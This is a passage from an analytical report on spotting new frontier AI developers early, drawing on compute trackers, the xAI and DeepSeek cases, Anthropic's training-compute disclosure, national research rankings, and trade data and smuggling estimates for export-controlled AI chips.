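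Only three of the sites in July 2026 were in China. The older dataset captures 10–20% of Chinese capacity, about the same share as elsewhere, but its details on China are worse. Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, and some combine several sites into one total. American sanctions had followed earlier announcements, which gave Chinese owners reason to say less. In 2022 China also stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the international ranking of supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports were later redacted or replaced with malware.

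Commercial trackers have more detail but charge for it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, September 2026) counted more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. Earlier published estimates of that capacity had differed 15-fold. These estimates cover all data-centre capacity, so they don't show how much of it any AI developer can use.

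### Large buyers without a frontier model

Chip purchases are a weaker indicator than the xAI case alone suggests. Pilz and colleagues also collected public estimates of how many chips eight large companies had acquired by the end of 2024. Apple had about 180,000 H100s, nearly as many chips as Colossus had a few months later, and Tencent had acquired 230,000 chips of the same generation in 2024 alone, but neither company had a frontier model.

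All eight companies had at least 170,000 chips. An observer who took 150,000 chips as a sign that the owner would soon have its own frontier model would have been right about Google, arguably right about Meta and ByteDance, and wrong about Apple and Tencent. Amazon and CoreWeave rent chips to other developers, and Microsoft's machines trained OpenAI's models, so in those cases the observer would have identified the wrong company. The chip estimates are rough, but Apple was not a frontier developer, whatever its exact count.

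A large training run is stronger evidence than a large purchase, though it can also be a false alarm. The 25 largest known runs as of March 2025 included runs by the oil company Saudi Aramco and by Inflection and Reka, two start-ups that had hired researchers from leading labs. None of the three kept competing at the frontier, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

xAI differed from Apple in several observable ways by mid-2024. Musk had said the chips were for training the next Grok, the company had already built models, and it was putting the chips in one place. An observer who required all of these along with the purchase would have avoided most of the false alarms. With only one clear success to learn from, though, it is easy to choose conditions that fit afterwards.

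Any warning threshold based on a number of chips also goes out of date. The leading supercomputers grew from tens of thousands of chips to 200,000 between 2019 and 2025, and their performance doubled every nine months, so an observer trying to spot the next frontier developer has to keep raising the threshold. An observer watching for a fixed dangerous capability has to keep lowering it, because the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, according to the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

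### Anthropic's correction to outside estimates

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published measurements of Anthropic's models going back several years, giving outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. Public estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

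In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, one of the outside estimators, explained where such a mistake can come from. He had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series by working backwards from the price of using the model, with assumptions about profit margins, how efficiently the chips ran, the precision of the arithmetic and the amount of training data. After Anthropic's disclosure, he changed several of these assumptions and halved his estimate of the chips involved, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Both sets of assumptions fit the prices, so he could not have used the prices to tell which was right.

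Other published figures are higher still. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* cites roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for leading models, which may be correct for some of them. Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, and Nesov points out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶.

Compute also doesn't fully reflect what happens after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model then practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. Reinforcement learning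 needs chips too, but an observer who sees only the chips can't tell how well a developer uses them.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But Kaplan objects to using the compute of a single training run as a measure of capability, and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's AI safety laws. Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower that threshold to 10²⁵, so the disclosure also helps its case.

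Anthropic's spending fits Kaplan's account. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. The rest includes spending on serving customers and on research.

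Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI itself caused less than half of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research, after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic gave its researchers. The evaluation group METR had put the share at 80%. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling compute alone makes progress about 37% faster. The exponents are assumptions, but on this view large chip purchases still help show which developers will keep improving. They are much less useful for predicting how capable the next model will be.

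### Rented chips and scattered sites

xAI itself shows how a developer can get close to the frontier without a site to observe. It trained Grok 2, released in August 2024, on Oracle's cloud. Musk said xAI had rented 24,000 H100s for it. By the conversion above, those chips need about 38 MW, in a building that belongs to somebody else and serves other customers. Satellite images might reveal the building, but only Oracle and xAI would know who was using it.

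The same 24,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. If that is enough for many of the best models of 2026, a tracker that concentrates on gigawatt sites is monitoring sites about 25 times larger than a newcomer needs. backslashN and another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than advocates of international compute monitoring had assumed. Nesov answered that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successors takes more.

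Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models across more than one campus, and Pilz and colleagues expect the practice to grow as companies struggle to get enough power in one place. Their dataset treats each campus as a separate supercomputer and leaves out any with less than 1% of the leading supercomputer's performance, so it can't show that several sites are working on one model. Epoch AI's *Data centers* can instead overstate the capacity available to a single run, because it groups buildings that are usually less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them.

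Owners can overstate their plans as well as hide them. In December 2024 Memphis's chamber of commerce announced that xAI would expand Colossus to at least a million chips, and three months later Colossus had 200,000. xAI was raising money and recruiting at the time, and publicity helped with both. A developer that already has money and staff and wants to avoid attention can rent chips from several cloud companies without announcing it. Each cloud company would know about its own share of the work, but public trackers would have no new building, turbine or permit to find.

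## DeepSeek: papers, hiring and national rankings before 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier with far less publicity than xAI. It was funded by High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades on mathematical models, so it had no outside investors to impress. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, seldom spoke to the press. But DeepSeek published its methods in detail.

On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI first previewed its o1 model, DeepSeek released R1 and let anyone download its weights. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working at length before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, it did about as well as o1.

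### What was public before R1

| Date public | What appeared | Lead time before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Interview with Liang, reporting about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 20 months |
| January 2024 | First DeepSeek paper, on a 67-billion-parameter model | 12 months |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath, which introduces the training method GRPO | 11 months |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, at a very low price | 8 months |
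| 17 July 2024 | Second interview with Liang | 6 months |
| August 2024 | Paper on the Fire-Flyer computing cluster | 5 months |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, a first reasoning model | 2 months |
| 25 December 2024 | Weights of DeepSeek-V3, with a technical report soon after | 26 days |

The items from before September 2024 are relevant to a broader forecast, that DeepSeek would soon build a model near the frontier. They could not have been used to forecast R1 specifically, because OpenAI had not yet shown o1 and there was nothing for R1 to match.

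High-Flyer's chips were public knowledge in China by May 2023. The journalist Lily Yu (于丽丽, 2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that the fund had spent about a billion yuan on a computer with some 10,000 A100s. She cited an estimate that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 graphics chips. The others were big technology companies, and Yu judged that, on computing power alone, High-Flyer could have trained its own ChatGPT before they did.

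In August 2024 DeepSeek's engineers described the cluster in detail in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024). They reported that they had built it in 2021 from a cheaper version of the A100, using 122 network switches instead of the 1,320 that Nvidia's standard design would have needed. Each chip did 83% as much work as in Nvidia's system, and the whole cluster cost about half as much.

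An outsider could have estimated training compute from this with the formula used for xAI. The engineers measured 220 trillion operations per second per chip. At half that rate, 10,000 chips running for 90 days would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 30 times GPT-3's training compute and about two and a half times what DeepSeek-V3 later needed. The chips reported in 2023 were therefore enough, in theory, to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's class.

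The A100 cluster was poorly suited to V3. An and colleagues had chosen its chips when most popular models had fewer than a billion parameters, and V3 has 671 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on newer H800 chips, which were not included in the chip counts in the 2023 interview or the Fire-Flyer paper. The A100s were a good reason to put High-Flyer on a watch list of five companies, but they were not enough to predict when it would build a model like V3.

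### GRPO, a published precursor

PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method for language models, trains an extra model, typically of comparable size, to estimate how well an answer is going. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes this extra model and instead compares several answers to the same question with one another.

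The model writes a group of G answers to a question, and a scorer gives each one a reward r. In the simplest version, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64. Suppose 16 of the 64 answers are right and earn 1, and the other 48 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The group's own average has done the extra model's job, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

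Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a small model with 7 billion parameters, using about 144,000 mathematics questions. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, close to GPT-4's 52.9%. It also improved on a Chinese mathematics test not used in this training.

The paper also contained a reason not to expect much more from reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues asked the model each question several times. After reinforcement learning, its most common answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one answer was right had not risen. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and the researchers concluded that the gain did not seem to come from better "fundamental capabilities". A careful reader in February 2024 could have inferred that DeepSeek had a very good small model for mathematics and a training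 method that needed little compute, but would have had little basis for predicting R1.

The same paper became more significant seven months later, in September 2024, when OpenAI showed o1 and said that large-scale reinforcement learning had produced the model's reasoning. DeepSeek had already published GRPO, a compute-efficient way to do reinforcement learning on mathematics, and later used it to train R1. Anyone monitoring publications therefore has to go back to old papers whenever a new capability appears, to see who already has the methods it depends on.

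### From V2 to V3

DeepSeek became known in its industry through DeepSeek-V2, which it priced at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens, roughly a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance undercut that on 15 May 2024, charging 0.8 yuan. On 21 May, Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97% to 0.5 yuan, and four hours later Baidu made two of its models free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Tencent and iFlytek followed the next day, according to Yicai's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*.

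A low price alone is poor evidence of skill, because a rich company can sell at a loss. Liang said that DeepSeek still made a small profit at 1 yuan and that its larger rivals had much higher costs. Outsiders couldn't check the accounts, but DeepSeek had published V2's design. V2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (21 billion out of 236 billion). It also compresses the data it stores about the text so far, which then takes up 93% less memory than in DeepSeek's previous large model. These savings made the price believable and showed that DeepSeek could improve on the standard design as well as copy it.

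In the July 2024 interview, Liang named mathematics and code as one of DeepSeek's three main bets. He compared them to the board game Go, because a computer can check the result, so a system might reach a high level by teaching itself. DeepSeek trained R1, released six months later, much as he had described.

The first direct evidence came on 20 November 2024, when DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview on its website. DeepSeek claimed that the model matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks and promised to release open models soon. Maginative noted that the company had published no detailed benchmarks or description of the architecture. Users could send only 50 messages a day and couldn't examine the model itself. The announcement still gave 61 days' specific warning of an open-weight reasoning model, less than the 90 days software vendors usually get to fix a flaw.

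V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, appeared on Christmas Day. The programmer Simon Willison noticed the weights before any announcement and wrote that the release looked "very significant". In *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, he also passed on an early result that put V3 second on a coding leaderboard, behind o1.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, the figure that Fortune (2026) and many others have quoted. Readers could check whether the reported hours were plausible from the model's size and training data. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the reported hours, that is 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations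 per second per chip, an ordinary rate equal to a third of the chip's 16-bit maximum.

DeepSeek noted that the figure covers only the final training run. In Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and Meta's copy of it, experiments and failed runs brought the total computing cost to about four times that of the final run. The same ratio would put V3 at a little over $20 million. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, cite experts who put the true compute cost near half a billion dollars. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 90 times the reported hours, so it is more plausible as the price of the company's whole stock of chips than as the cost of one model.

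By the end of December, DeepSeek had a strong base model, a published method for reinforcement learning, a working reasoning model and a public promise to release one, so the main uncertainty was the release date.

### Who noticed

Most of the people who recognized DeepSeek's importance early had read its V2 paper. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards" and that Chinese models would be as much of a force as Chinese drones and electric cars. The chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, thought the paper might be the best of the year. Andrew Carr, who had worked at OpenAI, used the paper's training setup for his own models.

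ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the July interview, called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". The newsletter mentions R1-Lite-Preview, so the translation came out after 20 November 2024, and ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed it by 31 December. Language, as well as secrecy, can delay reporting. ChinaTalk's readers got the interview at least four months after readers of Chinese did, which used up most of its six months' notice.

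ChinaTalk also repeated a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, although DeepSeek admitted to only 10,000 A100s. ChinaTalk called the difference "orders of magnitude". If all 50,000 were as fast as an H100, the difference in computing power would be about 16-fold, or a little over one order of magnitude.

These people were right about the company, but none of them gave a date or named a capability that DeepSeek would reach. Advice to watch a particular lab helps people decide what to read, but it can hardly turn out false, so it is little evidence of how well the same people would forecast.

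Others with more information drew weaker conclusions. One of Liang's business partners had heard him describe his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster. "We didn't take him seriously," the partner told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2025) reports, because only giants like ByteDance and Alibaba seemed capable of it. A former ChinaTalk guest wrote under the translation that in October 2023 they had expected China to lag for a while.

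When the stock market reacted on 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out about $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American industry. V3 and its stated cost had been public for a month by then. Investors had not acted on that information, though the fall doesn't prove they had never heard of DeepSeek, since a share price reflects guesses about future demand for chips.

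### Chinese developers with similar signs

The signs that DeepSeek would produce R1 look clear in hindsight. In May 2024 China had more than 200 large language models, according to a count cited by Fortune (2024), which named those of Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance as the most prominent. Many of the developers of these 200-plus models showed some of the same signs as DeepSeek.

ByteDance had a cluster of more than 10,000 chips and had published a paper about it. DeepSeekMath scored 51.7% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 49.2% for Baichuan's model and 47.9% for Zhipu's. Five large companies matched or followed DeepSeek's price cut within about two weeks. Wang Huiwen, a well-known founder, put $50 million of his own money into a start-up in early 2023 and sold it to his former company Meituan within months. An observer who reacted to any one of these signs would have raised many false alarms.

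A combination of conditions works better. DeepSeek had the chips, published new designs, released its weights and put research before products. According to Yu, it was the only one of China's seven leading model start-ups that had not built consumer applications and the only one that had never raised outside money. Among the large companies, Alibaba came closest to this profile, and in late November 2024 it released the weights of its own reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. As with xAI, though, these conditions are based on a single success.

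It would also have been easier to predict that some Chinese developer would match o1 by early 2025 than to predict that DeepSeek would. The broader forecast could have come true without DeepSeek, since Moonshot announced a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the day DeepSeek released R1. Moonshot said its model matched o1, though it kept the weights private. The broader forecast is nearly as useful to a defender, because an attack works the same way whoever trained the model.

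Whether a warning counts as false also depends on how long one waits. Zhipu had nothing comparable to R1 in January 2025, so a warning about it would have looked false then. By 2026 it had built GLM 5.3, the model behind the Firefox attacks. Baichuan, by contrast, turned to medical AI and stopped competing to build the best general model.

### DeepSeek's authors

Hiring from rival labs gave notice of xAI, but DeepSeek did not recruit this way. Liang started recruiting at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, and favored ability over experience. He said that the V2 team consisted mostly of new graduates, late-stage doctoral students and people a few years out of university, and that nobody on it had returned from abroad. A monitor who tracked well-known researchers' job changes would have missed DeepSeek's hiring.

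Zegart and Johnston studied this team for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. They searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers and their authors, for the 223 people credited in five DeepSeek papers, from the first in January 2024 to the R1 paper. They found profiles for 211 and past institutions for 201. Among those 201 people, 111 (55%) had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, most of them for just a year.

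Zegart and Johnston call DeepSeek an early-warning indicator of America's eroding advantage in talent. Their study came too late to warn of R1, because they collected the data in February 2025. Similar work might have been possible sooner, since three of the five papers were out by June 2024 and OpenAlex was already available.

The number of authors, the most obvious signal in those papers, would have been misleading. It rose 81% in four months, from 86 on the first paper to 156 on the V2 paper. But the first paper also named 53 contributors, mainly data annotators, whom DeepSeek did not count as authors. With them included, the total grew 12%, from 139 to 156, so most of the apparent growth was a change in who got credit. The number of people listed under research and engineering did grow 40% between V2 and V3, from 107 to 150, but outsiders learned that only when V3 was finished.

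The share of DeepSeek authors trained entirely in China, 55%, would not have helped either. Zegart and Johnston compared DeepSeek's citation counts with those of OpenAI's o1 team, but they did not collect the same data for Zhipu, Baichuan or Alibaba. If those teams had similar shares, the 55% does not explain why DeepSeek succeeded and they did not. A June 2026 update (Hoover Institution, 2026) extended the work to 356 authors and seven papers and found a share of 53.5%. The figure describes the Chinese labour market well and supports the narrower point that a Chinese company can staff a frontier project without recruiting abroad.

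The names on the papers were a better clue. Three of the four people who led the work on DeepSeekMath, Zhihong Shao, Qihao Zhu and Daya Guo, were also among the four core contributors to DeepSeek's coding model in June 2024. All three later became core contributors to R1. By the summer of 2024, an observer could have seen that DeepSeek was keeping the inventors of GRPO together on subjects where a computer can check the answers. Zegart and Johnston could not show the whole pattern because the five papers they studied do not include DeepSeekMath.

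The underlying OpenAlex records also contain errors, and probably merge some of DeepSeek's staff with other people of the same name. Zegart and Johnston conclude from citation data that the team was more experienced than its reputation suggested, with an average of 61 publications per author and a median of 24, which is hard to reconcile with a team of recent graduates. They list Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel-cell company among the authors' American affiliations. They also say that Liang moved repeatedly between China and the United States, while his interviewer wrote that his background had always been local.

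Such mistakes are common. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked the catalogue against the publication records of 2,700 scientists in China, the United States and Europe, and found that it often fails to separate people with identical names. One profile, for a Zhang Zhiguo, combined three unrelated sets of institutions. Chinese names are especially prone to this because many different names look the same in the Latin alphabet. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* warns that a wrong affiliation can now hold up a grant or trigger a review for foreign influence.

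These errors mean the 55% may be too low or too high. A merged record can give someone a foreign career they never had, which would make the figure too low. OpenAlex builds its records from papers, so it misses a master's degree abroad that led to no publication, which would make the figure too high. The rough finding that about half the team never left China is probably right. The results for the nine authors with five or more years in America are less certain, because a merged record would also show a long foreign career and thousands of citations.

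### National trackers

Governments often rely on measures that rank whole countries. Four were prominent before DeepSeek released R1: the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Global AI Talent Tracker of the American think tank MacroPolo, and Stanford University's annual AI Index.

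| Tracker | What it counts | Data available when R1 appeared |
|---|---|---|
| ASPI | Each country's share of the most-cited 10% of papers, in 64 technologies | Papers from 2019–2023 |
| CSET | AI papers, patents and investment by country, with a separate tool for selected companies | Recent papers; patents at least 18 months old, because patent offices usually keep applications secret that long |
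| MacroPolo | Where authors at a leading AI conference took their first degree and where they work | Papers from 2022 |
| AI Index | Papers, patents, investment and notable models, among much else | Mostly 2023 |

ASPI's tracker could not have identified DeepSeek, because its data ended before DeepSeek's first paper appeared in January 2024. Even an edition with current data would have been slow to do so, since papers take time to collect citations. The August 2024 edition ranked China first in 57 of the 64 technologies. The United States still led in the other seven, including natural language processing, the field closest to large language models.

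MacroPolo's data were older but more useful. The share of top researchers at the conference who had earned their first degree in China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, and the share working there rose from 11% to 28%. Someone who read this in early 2024 had good reason to believe Liang's claim that he could find the people he needed in China, but the data supported the same claim equally well for every other AI company there.

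National rankings are generally weak as a warning. China had been at or near the top in AI papers and patents for years, and an indicator that is always high can't give any lead time because there is no change to detect.

Smaller countries are a harder test for national rankings. In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded body in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B, which was for a while the highest-ranked open model on a popular leaderboard. In September the Paris start-up Mistral released Mistral 7B, which beat larger open models. Neither France nor the United Arab Emirates was among the leading countries by number of AI papers. The AI Index counted eight notable models from France and three from the Emirates in 2023, but it published those numbers in April 2024, after both models were out.

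More specific signals had appeared earlier. The Abu Dhabi institute had announced a large Arabic language model in April 2022, 13 months before Falcon-40B. It trained Falcon on chips rented from Amazon, so a search for new data centres would have found nothing. Mistral's three founders came from Meta and DeepMind and raised €105 million in June 2023, within weeks of starting the company and three months before their first model. The same pattern of hiring and funding also preceded Grok 3, and a newspaper reader could have spotted it. A few dozen people and some rented chips are too few to noticeably change a national total.

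### How citation and patent counts can mislead

Researchers can raise their citation counts by citing themselves, by agreeing to cite one another, or by buying papers and citations from companies. Measures based on the most-cited papers are sensitive to this because they depend on a cut-off. In a field of 1,000 papers, 100 are in the top 10%. If a group lifts ten of its own papers into the top 10%, it pushes ten others out and can raise its country's share by up to ten percentage points. A large country's share also rises, without any bad intent, when its researchers mostly cite colleagues at home.

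Citation counts are also a lagging indicator, because fame raises them. The median for DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 citations in the first Hoover study to 681 in the update, partly because other researchers quickly took up DeepSeek's work in 2025. A monitor who ranked teams by citations would have rated DeepSeek much higher after its breakthrough than before.

Some inflation comes from duplicate records. Among 900 American scientists, Zhao and Chen found 391 with at least one paper that OpenAlex listed more than once, and for one Chinese scientist, 8 of 23 papers were duplicates. Of 463 papers they examined closely, 162 had the wrong publication year. An error of one year is as long as most of the lead times in the DeepSeek case.

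Patents are easier to inflate than citations, because a government can pay for them. Chinese local governments subsidised applications for years, until the national patent office told them in 2021 to phase out the payments by 2025. Companies can also split one invention into several filings. According to the AI Index, China accounted for 61% of the world's AI patents in 2022 and the United States for 21%, although the best-known language models at the time were American. Analysts can reduce the problem by counting only inventions that the owner has also patented abroad, where filing is expensive. But owners usually file abroad up to a year after filing at home, which delays this count.

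## Controlled chips in China: export data and production estimates

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so these crossed a border to reach DeepSeek, and customs officials should have recorded them. Export data could therefore show that a country's developers are gathering chips, months before they train anything. But the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, so the buyers most important to monitor also have the strongest reasons to keep their purchases out of the data.

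### The American rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast the chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia then made the H800, which computes about as fast as the H100 but communicates more slowly. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the limits to cover such chips from 17 November 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. The US government restricted the H20 too in April 2025 but relented in July. China then limited H20 imports.

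In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, an improved H100. Conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China at half of what American customers receive. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200, B300 and GB300, remain off limits to Chinese companies. In May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that this restriction also covers their foreign subsidiaries, a requirement that Quartz (2026) dates to November 2023.

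The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres abroad now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the chips are for a company with an American parent. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that sellers with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the new licences.

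These changes make it hard to compare smuggling figures from different years. For example, selling an H800 to a Chinese company was legal in mid-2023 but would have been a crime at the end of that year.

### What trade records show

Nearly all countries classify traded goods with the same six-digit customs codes. Codes beginning with 8471 cover computers, including servers, while those beginning with 8473 cover computer parts and 8542 integrated circuits. None is specific to AI, so a server with eight H100s can have the same code as one that runs a company's email. Analysts can partly separate the two by price, because the AI server may cost $300,000, but many published tables give only monthly totals.

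The exporting and importing countries each record every legal shipment. If the importing country's figure is much larger, some exporters may have misdeclared their goods. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

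The method works here because importers and exporters have different incentives. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so an importer has little reason to lie to Chinese customs. An exporter in Malaysia has more reason to lie because it may be breaking American rules and, since 2025, Malaysian ones.

Such gaps can also have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but that rarely adds more than a tenth, or $60 million here. A larger gap can arise because importers usually record where a product was made, while exporters record where they think it is going. If a Malaysian factory sends servers to Singapore and a dealer there sells them to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. That could account for some of the missing $3.2 billion, but the totals don't show how much.

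Company accounts are even harder to interpret. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue, about $24 billion, to Singapore. The figure shows where customers are billed, though some observers took it as a sign of diversion on a huge scale. Nvidia said in the same accounts that it shipped less than 2% of its sales to Singapore, and later that nearly all the AI computing hardware billed there was for American companies. Billing addresses are therefore almost useless for locating chips, but Nvidia's explanation doesn't rule out diversion, since a buyer can forward chips from wherever they arrive.

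### A jump in shipments to Malaysia

Taiwan assembles many of the world's AI servers, so its exports give an early view of where the servers go. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. That is about a 550-fold increase in two years. American officials already suspected Malaysia of being a hub for re-exporting goods. That month, according to Fortune (2025), Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips.

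Smuggling could explain this jump, but so could Malaysia's boom in data centres. Buyers may also have been hurrying to get chips before May, when an American rule that would have limited sales to most countries was due to take effect. The American government dropped the rule before then. All three factors could have contributed.

An analyst could test these explanations against the electricity supply. The servers in the largest American smuggling case cost about $31,000 per chip. At that price, $1.87 billion would buy about 60,000 chips, which would need around 95 MW by the conversion used for xAI's H100s, and more if they were Blackwells. If Malaysia's data centres had added much less power capacity than that, some of the chips would be unaccounted for, though they might be in storage until a data centre was ready.

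Chinese import figures provide a second test. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in March alone were worth half as much as all the servers China recorded importing from Malaysia in two years. Unless March was highly unusual, most of the servers probably stayed in Malaysia or went somewhere other than China. Some could have entered China under another customs code or without being recorded, but the jump in exports alone is weak evidence of that.

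Malaysia now requires permits to ship American AI chips onward. In October 2026, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that officials had seized servers declared as electric components. Falsely declared goods don't appear in the server statistics, so stricter enforcement can make the trade data look cleaner while smuggling continues.

### How many chips smugglers moved

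The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands. It expected larger operations to follow, and they did. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up around a tenth of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year.

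To get these figures, the researchers modelled two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buy in bulk and send part of each order to China. The researchers used press reports to set a range for each unknown, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, then drew random values from those ranges thousands of times to estimate the totals. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock in those listings implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

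Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers everything up to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many H100s, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. One half of the estimate starts from known cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains:

smuggled chips = (alleged chips × share that really reached China) / share of smuggling that anyone detected.

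The known smuggling cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of the largest case and all of the second largest are in doubt. Taking the midpoint for both leaves about 190,000, and subtracting another 20% for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation of this half has a median of 530,000.

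The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25%, partly because investigators detect around that share of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%.

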